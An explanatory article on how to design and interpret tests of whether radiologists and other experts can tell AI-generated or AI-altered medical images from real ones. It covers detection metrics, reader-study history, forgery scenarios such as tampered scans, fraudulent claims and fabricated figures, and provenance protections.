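# Measuring whether human experts can tell AI-generated artifacts from real ones

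## The real-or-fake test and its basic measures

Generative AI can produce X-rays, CT scans, microscope images and documents that look as if they came from real patients, specimens and offices. A real-or-fake test measures how well people who work with such material professionally can pick out the AI-made examples. Experts judge each item in a mixture of real and fake ones without knowing which is which. The test is fairly easy to run but harder to interpret, and most of the methods for interpreting it come by way of radiology, where researchers have spent nearly eighty years measuring how well radiologists read films.

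In the phrase "AI-generated artifact", an artifact is a made thing, whereas medical imaging normally uses the word for a flaw in a picture. In *Pathology-Aware Generative Adversarial Networks for Medical Image Augmentation* (2021), for example, "artifacts" are slight blemishes that made some images recognizable as synthetic. The person who judges the items is called a "reader", a term from radiology. A fake may be an item that AI generated whole or a real one that AI altered. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can an AI algorithm fool radiologists?* describes an early test of alteration, in which a Swiss group trained a program to add suspicious lesions to mammograms or remove them. Radiologists could not tell the altered images from the originals at low resolution, but did so easily at higher resolution.

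### One test from start to finish

For the test in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 320 chest X-rays from a hospital archive, each showing an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. They turned each patient's age, sex and reported findings into a written prompt. Two general-purpose image models, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, each made two fakes per case, one from the prompt alone and one from the prompt plus a real X-ray of a healthy person of the same sex and similar age. This gave 1,280 fakes to mix with the 320 real X-rays.

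The team shuffled all 1,600 images and showed them one at a time to four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience. With each image, the radiologists saw the patient's age and sex, the disease and one relevant finding. They knew they were looking for AI-made images, but not how many there were, and labeled each image synthetic or real. Their answers were correct 45.0% of the time for synthetic images (2,306 of 5,120) and 92.4% of the time for real ones (1,183 of 1,280).

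Other studies arrange the test differently. In *Synthetic Breast Ultrasound Images*, a 2024 study, six readers labeled 500 real and 500 synthetic scans, shown in random order, as real or synthetic. Two weeks later they did the same with only the lesions, cropped from those scans. Some tests show many items on one screen. In a forced-choice test, participants see a real item and a fake side by side and pick the fake.

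### Two opposite reasons for running it

Papers on medical imaging usually call the real-or-fake test a visual Turing test. *Analyzing Tumors by Synthesis* (2024) traces the name to Alan Turing's proposal for judging a machine by whether people can distinguish its behaviour from a human's. In *How to Fool Radiologists with Generative Adversarial Networks?*, Chuquicusma, Hussein and colleagues (2017) applied the test to lung nodules, the small spots on a CT scan that may or may not be cancer. They generated fake nodules with a generative adversarial network, in which one part of the program produces images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. Two radiologists looked at 18 screens of 36 nodules each, knowing that a screen might hold only real nodules, only fakes or a mixture. The stated objective was "to convince radiologists that our generated samples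 are actually the original samples".

The real-or-fake test predates both its name and the current kind of AI. In 2014, *Validation of a Low Dose Simulation Technique for Computed Tomography Images* used it to test whether its software could imitate CT scans taken with less radiation. Four radiologists made 640 judgments of "original" or "simulated", and 50.5% were correct.

The people who build the image generators run these tests, and they want their fakes to pass because realistic synthetic images could help train diagnostic software or teach students without exposing anybody's medical records. They therefore count it as a success when experts fail, and the scoring rules often say so. The 2021 work on pathology-aware networks states that accuracy near 50% "indicates superior performance". *Multi-Conditioned Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Model (mDDPM) for Medical Image Synthesis* (2024)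 counts the test as passed when experts sort no more than about half the images correctly, and its three radiologists scored 45.56%. Builders may also report success when an expert detects most of the fakes. In *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), one radiologist identified 30 of 50 synthetic nodules as fake and took the other 20 for real, which the paper presents as successful deception in 40% of cases.

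People worried about fraud run the same test hoping that experts will spot the fakes, and are alarmed when they can't. Mickael Tordjman, a radiology researcher at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York, led a study of 17 radiologists and warned that a fabricated fracture could support a fraudulent lawsuit, or that hackers could slip false images into hospital records. Experts' failures also attract attention and create a market for detection tools. In May 2026 AI or Not, a company that sells software for detecting fakes, advertised that its product had beaten the radiologists in Tordjman's study. It also reported that they had at first identified only 41% of the fakes, but that figure was the share of radiologists who noticed AI-made images before anyone had told them to expect any.

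The claim that experts cannot tell suits builders who want to show off a generator and people who want hospitals and journals to take forgery seriously. Neither interest makes a result false, but few people have a stake in the duller finding that experts can tell some of the time. Once Tordjman's radiologists knew that fakes were present, they sorted 75% of the images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which publishes the journal where the study appeared, headed its press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). The medical news site EMJ headed its report on the same study *Radiologists Can Spot Fake Radiographs, But Not Always*. When 182 radiologists in another study, by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh, caught 75.0% of the fakes, the trade site AuntMinnie ran the headline *Radiologists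 can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. Cronshaw and Williams concluded that the images were good enough both to train software and to be misused.

The two figures of 75 measure different things. Tordjman's counts correct answers on all images, real and fake, while Cronshaw and Williams's counts only those on fakes.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the false-alarm rate

A single percentage cannot fully describe a reader's performance, because a reader can make two kinds of error, calling a fake real or calling a real item fake. Suppose a reader judges 40 fakes and 60 real items.

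| | Reader answers "fake" | Reader answers "real" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake items | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Real items | 12 | 48 | 60 |

Sensitivity is the share of fakes that the reader calls fake, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of real items that the reader calls real, 48 out of 60, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of real items that the reader calls fake, 12 out of 60, or 20%; it is always whatever specificity leaves over from 100%. (Psychologists often use "sensitivity" for something else, an index of skill written d′, as *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* warns.)

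Sensitivity has to be compared with the false-alarm rate. This reader says "fake" to 75% of the fakes and only 20% of the real items, so the answers carry information. If a second reader says "fake" to 2 of the 40 fakes and 3 of the 60 real items, both rates are 5%, and the reader has shown no ability to tell the two apart. Yet a builder could truthfully report that 95% of the fakes passed as real, and an editor that 95% of the real items were not called fake. A reader who says "fake" to everything has a sensitivity of 100% but has also shown no ability to tell them apart, because the false-alarm rate is 100% too.

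In the 2014 CT simulation study, the radiologists showed almost no ability to tell simulated images from originals. They called 163 of 320 simulated images simulated, and 160 of 320 originals. In the 2021 work, the physician who judged the main set of synthetic images called 86% of the fakes fake, against 27% of the real images, so the fakes were far from passing by the builders' own rule.

Wang and colleagues' result shows how overall accuracy can mislead. Their radiologists answered correctly 3,489 times out of 6,400, or 54.5%, which is close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. But they called 45.0% of the fakes synthetic and only 7.6% of the real films, about a sixfold difference, so they were clearly not guessing, even though they missed most of the fakes. Accuracy was low because four-fifths of the images were fake and the radiologists were reluctant to call an image synthetic.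 Calling every image synthetic would have scored 80%. Accuracy depends on prevalence, the share of images that are fake, whereas sensitivity and specificity do not change merely because that share does.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on which answer a study counts as positive. In medicine, the positive answer is the condition the doctor is looking for, so a study of whether experts can detect fakes should count "fake" as positive, as Wang and colleagues do. *Analyzing Tumors by Synthesis* instead counts "real" as positive. It reports near-zero specificity for one radiologist and takes this as a sign that the synthetic tumors closely resembled real ones. With "fake" as the positive answer, the same result would be near-zero sensitivity, meaning that the radiologist called almost every synthetic tumor real. The tumors may well have been convincing, but a reader who always answered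 "real" would get the same score, so the figure should be reported with the false-alarm rate, the share of real tumors called fake.

Chuquicusma and colleagues reported specificity as the "true recognition rate", which was 58.56% for the radiologist with 13 years of experience and 93.52% for the one with 4. They also reported that some fakes passed as real in 67% of the experiments with the first radiologist and in 100% with the second. The second radiologist rarely called a real nodule fake but was fooled in more experiments, as one would expect of somebody reluctant to say "fake", so these results don't necessarily mean that this radiologist was worse at telling real nodules from fake ones.

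### The ROC curve and its area

A reader's criterion is how much suspicion they need before answering "fake". It can shift with the instructions, the expected number of fakes or the consequences of a mistake. A fair measure of skill should not change when only the criterion changes. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, whose name comes from the method's first use with radar, meets this requirement.

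To draw an ROC curve, the experimenter asks readers for a suspicion score, say from 1 (definitely real) to 6 (definitely fake), instead of a plain verdict. The cutoff for "fake" can then go anywhere on the scale. Suppose the invented reader in the table had given such scores. If only a 6 counts as "fake", the reader catches 16 of the 40 fakes and wrongly flags 3 of the 60 real items. If a 4 or more counts, the reader catches 30 fakes and wrongly flags 12 real items, as in the table. If anything above a 1 counts, the reader catches 36 fakes but wrongly flags 27 real items. Each cutoff gives one pair of rates. Plotted with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis, the pairs trace a curve from the bottom left corner, where the reader calls nothing fake, to the top right, where the reader calls everything fake.

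For a reader who is guessing, the two rates rise equally and the curve is a straight diagonal. Skill bends it towards the top left corner, where the reader catches every fake and mistakes no real item for a fake. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, explained why the curve is useful. If a doctor finds more lesions with a new imaging system but also raises more false alarms, the system may be better or the doctor may only have become less strict. The curve distinguishes the two, because being less strict moves the doctor along the same curve, while a better system lifts the whole curve.

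The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve as one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake looks more suspicious to the reader than a randomly chosen real item. For the invented reader, it is a little over 0.8. Metz and colleagues pointed out that the AUC is also the share of right answers the reader should get in a forced-choice test, where how strict or lax the reader is doesn't matter because one of the two items has to be the fake.

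The AUC does not show where on the curve a reader works in practice. A journal editor who cannot accept falsely accusing one honest author in five will care almost only about the left-hand end of the curve, where false accusations are rare. A test that collects only "real" or "fake" answers, as Wang and colleagues' did, yields a single point for each reader, which is not enough to draw the curve without further assumptions.

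### Why radiology had the tools

Radiologists took up these methods after learning how much expert readers disagreed. In the 1940s the United States was X-raying large numbers of people for tuberculosis, and the Veterans Administration wanted to know which of four types of film worked best. In *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, Yerushalmy (1947) tried to measure the sensitivity and specificity of each type, using five experts' readings of films from some 1,200 people. The differences between readers were much larger than any difference between types of film. On the same 1,256 full-size films, one expert found 50 people with signs of tuberculosis and another found 100. When one reader went through those films again two to three months later, 22% of the cases he called positive were ones he had not called positive the first time.

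Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, recounts follow-up work in which readers disagreed with each other in about 30% of cases and with their own earlier verdicts in about 20%. The volunteers in the studies of the early 1950s included Lee Lusted, a trainee radiologist who had worked on radar during the war. Engineers and psychologists were then developing ROC analysis to assess radar operators, who similarly had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft. According to Krupinski (2017), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, Lusted brought the method into medicine in the 1960s.

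ROC analysis separates skill from caution, but the result may still depend on which radiologists and which films a study happened to use. A multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study addresses this by having several readers judge the same items and allowing for chance in the choice of both readers and items. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz devised a widely used form of it. The US Food and Drug Administration often recommends the design for validating new technology, according to *G4 & the balanced metric family*. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives the usual size as 4 to 10 radiologists, with 25 to 100 cases each of disease and of no disease. The 2026 lung-nodule test had enough items by that standard, with 50 real and 50 synthetic nodules, but it had only one radiologist, so its result can't be generalized to others. Chuquicusma and colleagues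 had two radiologists, who agreed on what was real and what was generated only 44.91% of the time.

Metz and colleagues called it a fundamental requirement that the experimenter know the truth about every image. This requirement is easier to meet with forgery than with tuberculosis, because an experimenter who made the fakes knows exactly which they are. Yerushalmy did not know who was ill and had to rely on what most of his readers thought.

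These tools fit the real-or-fake test less well in another respect. Radiologists use them mainly to compare two ways of making an image, with the same readers using both. Chakraborty's textbook chapter *Hypothesis Testing* presents the comparison of a single AUC with a fixed value as a teaching example, and remarks that it is generally not useful for clinical purposes. A real-or-fake test usually has no second method to compare, so it measures how far the readers' AUC is from a fixed value of 0.5.

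## What could be forged, and what the test must answer

How far readers' AUC exceeds 0.5 depends on who they are, what kind of fakes they see and whether anyone has told them to look for fakes. To answer a practical question, a test has to match the forgery people are worried about. Somebody might alter a scan in a hospital's files, invent an injury for an insurance claim or lawsuit, make up a figure for a scientific paper, or mix synthetic records into a research dataset. These forgeries would deceive different people, who would have different things to compare them with and different reasons to be suspicious.

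Confirmed cases from 2025 and 2026 appear to be few. They involve video, billing records and an illustration. AI-made scans and faked experimental images are still mostly a risk researchers warn about.

### An altered scan in a hospital system

An attacker who gets into a hospital's network could change a patient's scan before a radiologist reads it. The change would deceive the radiologist first, and then the treating doctor, who relies on the radiologist's report. These two have more to check the image against than anyone in the other scenarios. They can compare it with earlier scans, symptoms and blood tests, and they can scan the patient again. But radiologists working through a day's list are looking for disease and have no particular reason to suspect tampering.

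Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *CT-GAN* that doctors sometimes treat a patient based on the scan alone, and that some conditions, such as torn knee cartilage, may not show up on other tests. An attack could also succeed even if doctors later discovered the mistake. For example, a politician told she has lung cancer might withdraw from an election before anyone repeats the scan.

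The researchers tested the idea with a generative adversarial network that edited CT scans of the lungs. It added one to four nodules, averaging 14.4 mm across, to scans without cancer, and erased every nodule from scans with cancer. The rest of each scan was real, so these were partial fakes. Three radiologists, with 2, 5 and 7 years of experience, first read 80 complete scans for lung cancer, spending about ten minutes on each. The researchers did not tell them what the experiment was for, or that 60 of the scans had been altered.

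| Scans in the unwarned phase | Readings (scans × 3 radiologists) | Readings that found cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added (30 scans) | 90 | 89 |
| Cancer erased (30 scans) | 90 | 9 |
| Untouched, with cancer (10 scans) | 30 | 29 |
| Untouched, without cancer (10 scans) | 30 | 0 |

The radiologists made only one mistake on the untouched scans, so they were competent at the task. On the altered scans, they nearly always gave the diagnosis the forger intended. Afterwards, only one mentioned anything odd, some noise around an erased nodule. This phase measured whether the forgery changed the diagnosis, which matters more to the patient than whether the radiologists noticed it. It gives no sensitivity or false-alarm rate because nobody had asked them whether the scans were real or fake.

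The researchers then explained the attack, gave the same radiologists 20 more scans, 10 of them altered, and asked them to identify added nodules, genuine nodules and places where the program had erased one. Added nodules became easier to catch. On average the radiologists were right 61% of the time about whether a nodule was genuine, although they still mistook most of the added ones for real (70% according to the paper's results section, 60% according to its introduction). Even with the warning, they showed no ability to find erasures. Between them, the three radiologists flagged 2 of 30 erasures (a sensitivity of 7%) and 5 of 23 places where nothing was missing (a false-alarm rate of 22%).

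The radiologist with five years of experience worked out a pattern that gave away several of the added nodules. In a further test, a cruder program had pasted tumors from other patients into 10 of 20 scans. The same radiologist caught all ten fakes but also called three of the ten real scans fake.

Mirsky and colleagues argued that more readers would probably not have changed the results, because the three agreed so closely (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But that agreement was about diagnoses. One reader noticed something that gave several fakes away, and a group of three can't show how common such readers are. The mixture of scans was also unlike any hospital's, with three in four altered in the first phase and half in the second. The experiment is seven years old, and image generators have improved a great deal since. It is good evidence that altered scans can mislead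 radiologists who aren't expecting them, but it doesn't reliably show how many of today's fakes a typical radiologist would catch.

With a hospital's permission, the team also showed that an intruder could reach the scans. They intercepted images of a medical dummy between the scanner and the hospital's archive, which was possible because the images were unencrypted. Neither the team nor Mickael Tordjman, who gave a similar warning with his 2026 study of ChatGPT-made X-rays, reported anyone doing this to a real patient.

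### An invented injury in a claim or lawsuit

Insurers often have only the pictures that claimants send. The law firm Debevoise notes in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) that they pay for damage to cars and property on the basis of these images. A claims handler could ask for the original file, call the hospital that supposedly took the X-ray or send the claimant to another doctor, but on a small claim any of these may cost more than paying the claim. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) test photographs of the kind used as legal evidence. They note that people who settle everyday disputes often work under time pressure and rarely see the object itself.

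Claims handlers expect some fraud, but not necessarily this kind. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* reports a survey of anti-fraud professionals, conducted with the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which only 7% said their organization was more than moderately prepared for fraud that uses AI. None of the respondents who worked in insurance said so. SAS sells fraud-detection software, so it has an interest in the result.

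The documented cases are quite different from a forged scan. One is an accusation of insurance fraud involving property. In June 2026 a North Carolina woman faced charges of using an AI app to make her belongings look badly damaged in photographs, and of taking other pictures of damaged items from the internet. She had sought $4,876, according to the North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Guilford County woman faces insurance fraud, related charges* (2026).

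People have pleaded guilty to fraud that involved health care records forged with AI. In July 2026 four men admitted defrauding Minnesota's Medicaid program, which pays for care for people on low incomes, of about $2.2 million. They had billed it for helping some 350 people with housing, and when insurers asked for supporting documents, the men made them up with ChatGPT (U.S. Department of Justice, *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud*). In February two men from Philadelphia had pleaded guilty to a similar fraud on the same program, worth about $3.5 million. HHS-OIG's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud* (2026), from the health department's inspector general, describes the charges against them as the first such charges in Minnesota to involve AI. In both cases, insurers had already begun to ask questions when the men forged the records. A test that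 reflects this should use auditors who have some doubts about the claim, even if nobody has mentioned AI to them.

People have forged X-rays for money without AI. The president of an Ohio portable X-ray company falsified images to get through a Medicaid audit, according to AuntMinnie's *President of Ohio portable x-ray firm gets 15-year prison term*. Investigators found that he had repeatedly used the same image, sometimes for different patients. A program that produces a new image each time would remove that clue.

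A fake submitted in a lawsuit faces an opponent who wants to discredit it and can demand the original file, question witnesses and hire an expert. In September 2025 a California judge, Victoria Kolakowski, ended *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute, because the claimants had submitted deepfake videos. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the person in the videos spoke in a monotone and seemed robotic, and that the mouth did not match the words. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake videos and images lead to terminating sanctions* (2025) also quotes the point that Apple's AI features arrived only with iOS 18 and needed an iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max, which nobody could have learned from watching the videos.

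American federal judges rarely see evidence challenged as a deepfake. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, heard from 931 judges in a survey released in March 2026. Only 15 had ever seen a party challenge audiovisual evidence as a deepfake, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, and ten of those had seen just one challenge in 2024 and 2025. Because the survey counted challenges, it would miss any fake that nobody questioned and include mistaken accusations. One of the four cases the researchers traced involved a clip that someone had only zoomed in on. In another, an informant gave prosecutors false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment, and the truth came out only at the informant's own sentencing. It is unclear whether AI was involved in that case.

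The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules of evidence in federal courts, decided in May that deepfakes did not yet justify an amendment because few courts had had to deal with them. It has drafted one to keep in reserve. Under the draft, a party who calls an exhibit an AI fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic. If the first party's evidence were a radiologist's opinion, the court would want to know how often that radiologist calls real films fake.

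None of these cases depended on a medical scan. The fabricated fracture in Tordjman's warning was hypothetical, as were the spinal fracture and small brain hemorrhage that Mirsky and colleagues imagined claimants adding to their own scans.

### Fabricated figures in a paper

A false figure in a scientific paper would have to deceive the journal's editors and reviewers and, after publication, everyone who relies on the paper. They can compare the figure with others in the paper, with earlier publications and, if the journal asks for it, with the raw data. Reviewers read mainly to judge the science and tend to trust the images, but some journals also have staff who check images for manipulation.

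Gu, Wang and colleagues (2022) explained in *AI-enabled image fraud in scientific publications* why the usual checks may fail. People who fake figures by hand generally copy, crop or retouch existing images, which leaves repeated patches or traces of editing that checkers can find. A generative model can produce a new image with neither. It can also change the details of a published image while keeping its general look, so that the forger can present the result as a separate experiment. Gu and colleagues pointed out that the forger needs only one image to succeed and can discard any that a detection program catches. A test that uses unselected generator output may therefore make detection look easier than it would be in practice.

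At that time nobody had reported a case. In June 2026 Li warned in *AI images are more convincing than ever* that such images were infiltrating journals and undermining trust in science. One confirmed example came a month later, when the leading journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the aging brain. According to a Chinese news article by 李 and 梅 (2026), *谁的锅？* ("Whose Fault?"), the commentary's authors had formatted their references with an AI tool, and most of the dozen or so references did not exist. They had also generated the first figure with AI, against the journal's rules. The editors had noticed the fake references. The commentary reported no experiments of its own, so its AI-generated figure was not faked evidence.

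Two other retractions from late 2026 concern papers that appeared before today's image generators. Retraction Watch's *Another Sydney investigation of astrophysicist leads to retraction* (2026) reports that a University of Sydney investigation judged several figures in a 2014 space physics paper "likely fabricated". Retraction Watch's *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026) describes how the *American Economic Review* retracted a 2019 paper about a work program in postwar Italy after someone who knew typefaces noticed modern lettering in images supposedly produced in the mid-twentieth century. The choice of readers matters because a test using only economists might have suggested that experts could not detect the problem.

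### Synthetic records in a research dataset

Researchers who download thousands of scans or patient records may never look at most of them. If some are synthetic, the error passes into their results and any diagnostic software they train. They could compare an item with its file header, the rest of the collection or the records of the hospital that supplied it, but they would first need a reason to check.

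Synthetic data also enters medical research openly. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) describes a statistical tool that a group led by Virginia Tech developed to check that AI-generated images are accurate enough to use in clinical trials of new imaging devices. Such images would become a problem if they lost their labels or if somebody added them without saying so. Fakes that could get mixed in with real images are already public. Mirsky and colleagues published their altered scans, and Tordjman's team published a set of deepfake X-rays for teaching, as RSNA reported.

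Contaminating a research dataset is probably the most speculative of the four scenarios. Mirsky and colleagues listed falsifying and sabotaging research among an attacker's possible aims but gave no example of a contaminated dataset. One fake among thousands of records may do little harm, so a test should focus more on whether checking a sample would reveal a problem with the collection than on whether a reader can identify a particular fake.

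### Turning a scenario into a test

The table separates insurance claims from lawsuits because a claims handler and an expert witness look at the same picture in very different circumstances. The prevalence entries are rough judgments, since nobody has good figures.

| Scenario | Readers | Whole or partial fake | Warning | Prevalence | Viewing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scan in a hospital | Radiologists who read that type of scan | Partial: a finding added or erased | None at first, then a warned phase | Very low in practice, so as few fakes as the test can afford | Complete scan on a diagnostic workstation, with earlier scans and patient details, at normal speed |
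| Invented injury in an insurance claim | Claims handlers and the insurer's medical reviewers | Either | General alertness to fraud, no mention of AI | Low | The file as submitted, with the claim papers, for a few minutes |
| Disputed injury in a lawsuit | Radiologists who act as expert witnesses | Either | Full | Higher, because experts see mainly images that somebody has challenged | Original file if there is one, other medical records, no time limit |
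| Fabricated figure in a paper | Reviewers in the field, editors, image-checking staff | Either, including the best of many attempts | None for reviewers, full for image checkers | Low | The figure as submitted, with the manuscript; raw data in a second round |
| Synthetic records in a dataset | Data curators and researchers who use the data | Mostly whole | Usually none | From none to a large share, so the test should vary it | Many items in quick succession, with file headers |

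The CT-GAN experiment fits the first row in most respects. It tested radiologists on complete scans, used partial fakes and included a phase without a warning, but far too many of the scans were altered. The chest X-ray test by Wang and colleagues is closer to the lawsuit row because its radiologists were warned, although an expert witness would have much more information than they did. We can infer little from its result about an ordinary hospital, where nobody has warned radiologists about fakes.

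Experimenters can seldom match the real prevalence of fakes exactly. If one scan in a hundred were fake, a test with 50 fakes would need 4,950 real scans, and at ten minutes a scan each radiologist would need more than 800 hours to read them all. Experimenters therefore have to use a higher proportion of fakes than readers would meet at work. Readers who keep coming across odd-looking scans may start to look for them, and the test would then no longer measure how unwarned readers perform.

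### Protections that do not depend on anyone's eye

Hospitals and journals can also check where a file came from and whether anybody has changed it. The basic tool is a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If even one pixel changes, the hash almost certainly changes too. Someone who recorded the hash when the file was new can recalculate it later and compare the two. This works only if a forger can't also replace the recorded hash, and it can't detect a file that was already fake when the hash was recorded.

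A digital signature goes further by tying the hash to a secret key, such as one stored in the scanner. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this scanner signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Mirsky and colleagues considered this the best way to detect their attack. DICOM, the standard file format for medical scans, already supported signatures in 2019, and some makers of hospital image archives offered the feature, but the team had not seen it in use. Tordjman's group still recommended signatures in 2026, linked to the technologist and attached when the image is taken.

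A valid signature would not expose a claimant who submits somebody else's genuine fracture scan, or an intruder who controls the scanner's computer and alters the image before it is signed. Screenshots, printouts and files converted to another format lose the signature. As long as most genuine scans are unsigned, a missing signature is weak evidence of forgery.

A comparable standard for ordinary photographs, C2PA, attaches a signed history of an image's origin and edits. Tan and colleagues argue for combining it with trained human reviewers and screening by AI models, because they found neither people nor models reliable alone. Tordjman's group also recommends invisible watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the image itself. In one version, tampering damages the pattern, which makes the tampering detectable. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues found no medical device that used such watermarks,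 and suggested that manufacturers might be wary of adding noise to images that doctors need for diagnosis.

Audit logs record who opened, changed or replaced a file. They are useful against a careless insider but less useful against an administrator who can edit the log. They can also miss tampering that happens elsewhere. In the CT-GAN demonstration, the researchers intercepted the scan before it reached the archive, whose log would presumably have shown a normal delivery. Encrypting the connection would make this attack harder, but a supplier with more than 2,000 installations told the team that its hospitals did not use encryption because it was "not common practice".

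Gu and colleagues recommended that scientific journals ask for the raw, high-resolution images, partly because generators in 2022 struggled to produce large, detailed pictures. That obstacle has been shrinking, but raw data still gives other scientists more to check, and a forger has to keep all of it consistent. Asking for raw images would not stop someone who is prepared to fabricate those too.

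How much a detection rate matters depends on which of these protections are working. If a hospital checks a signature on every scan, it matters less that radiologists hardly ever notice when a nodule has been removed. A claims handler looking at a picture on a claimant's phone has no such protection, so their own ability to spot a fake matters much more, though the insurer can still ask the hospital to send the scan directly.

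## Choosing the readers and the items

A real-or-fake test uses a few readers to represent a profession and a limited set of items to represent whatever a forger might produce. Its result applies only to the kinds of readers and items sampled. Wang and colleagues' study provides some evidence about radiologists, chest X-rays and two image models, but very little about pathologists, CT scans or future models. It helps to write down the intended conclusion first, for example "radiologists who read chest X-rays every week can recognize ones that a current commercial model generated", and then look for readers and items that fit it.

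### Who counts as an expert

Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019) point out in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* that people in medicine usually judge a doctor's expertise by title, training and years of experience, presumably because skill is hard to measure directly. They also describe evidence that radiologists' skill is narrow. In one experiment, radiologists were no better than laypeople at finding Waldo in crowded *Where's Waldo?* drawings. Even within radiology, performance may not carry over between searching a flat X-ray and scrolling through the slices of a CT scan, because the two tasks are so different.

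Years of experience have made little difference in several real-or-fake tests, but in two of them readers whose specialty matched the images did better. In *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis*, three groups of readers with different levels of experience sorted 58.0%, 60.5% and 59.8% of the images correctly. Tordjman's radiologists had between 0 and 40 years of experience, which did not correlate with their accuracy. RSNA reported that those who specialized in bones and joints did significantly better than the rest. In Cronshaw and Williams's test, according to AuntMinnie, experience made no difference (p = 0.57), but radiologists whose specialty matched the image were slightly more accurate than the others (80.7% against 76.9%, p = 0.012).

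Specialty seems to have mattered more in a test of retinal photographs. In *Synthesizing realistic high-resolution retina image by style-based generative adversarial network*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed 40 ophthalmologists 50 real and 50 synthetic photographs. In the paper, "real" is the positive answer, so the table reverses its figures to count "synthetic" as positive.

| Readers | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
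|---|---|---|
| 12 residents | 33% | 31% |
| 14 ophthalmologists with other specialties | 31% | 35% |
| 14 retina specialists | 45% | 22% |

Only the retina specialists were clearly more likely to call a fake image fake than to call a real photograph fake. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 51% for the residents (p = 0.03), although the two groups did not differ significantly in either sensitivity or false-alarm rate alone. The paper concludes that ophthalmologists could not distinguish the images, based on the average accuracy of all 40 readers (54%), most of whom were not retina specialists.

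An expert is best defined as somebody who regularly examines this kind of item at work, with a stated minimum workload. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, which is about diagnosis rather than forgery, required its radiologists to have read at least 2,000 mammograms in the past year. The number of scans somebody reads is still an imperfect guide. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* warns against interpreting any one measure of experience in isolation, since busy radiologists may also have better equipment or get more feedback. A study should therefore record each reader's specialty, recent workload and years in practice.

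A loose definition of "expert" makes results hard to use. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-generated medicine images* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared five medical students with five specialists on abdominal CT and brain MRI. The specialists reliably told real images from fake ones, but their fields were anesthesiology and pain medicine, and radiologists might do better or worse.

Readers' experience with AI images is also worth recording, though the evidence that it affects detection is mixed. In *Human vs. AI* (2024), participants who reported more experience viewing and making AI images tended to be better at detecting them. Cronshaw and Williams had radiologists rate their own familiarity with AI and found no such effect (p = 0.37). Asking readers how often they have made such images may be more informative.

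A comparison group of non-experts should judge the same items under the same conditions. The mammography study included 23 observers with no experience of mammograms. If non-experts catch as many fake X-rays as radiologists do, knowledge of anatomy probably doesn't explain how the fakes are detected. The cause could be an obvious flaw in the pictures or a mistake in preparing them. If radiologists do better, the gap roughly measures what their expertise adds.

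### Where the real items come from

Experimenters often take the real items from the generator's training data, as *Image Turing test and its applications on synthetic chest radiographs* and Kim and colleagues did. This helps because the real and fake images then share the look of the same hospital and scanners. But generators sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, and a test that includes such copies partly measures copying. Experimenters can avoid this by using real items from the same source that they kept out of the training data. Nobody outside the company can be sure what a commercial model was trained on, so a hospital's unpublished archive is safer than a public collection.

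The experimenter also has to be sure that the items presented as real are real. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) checked details such as the date, photographer and publisher for photographs from the internet. For scans, the simplest precaution is to use ones that a hospital archived before AI could generate convincing fakes, provided the equipment hasn't changed so much that the scans look old.

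Real items should be as varied as they are in practice, including blurred and badly positioned scans. If an experimenter removes every odd-looking real scan, readers will probably have a lower false-alarm rate in the study than they would at work.

### Random or hand-picked fakes

The simplest way to choose fakes is to generate a large number and draw some at random. The chest radiograph test drew each set of 100 at random from 50,000 synthetic images to avoid selection bias. Other researchers screen the fakes first. *Evaluating the performance of generative adversarial network-synthesized periapical images*, a test of dental X-rays, used only fakes that "seemed real at first glance". Kamali and colleagues made more than 3,000 images of people and kept 450 that they could not immediately recognize as AI-generated. Their 50,444 online participants found the selected images harder to detect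 than unselected ones from the same prompts.

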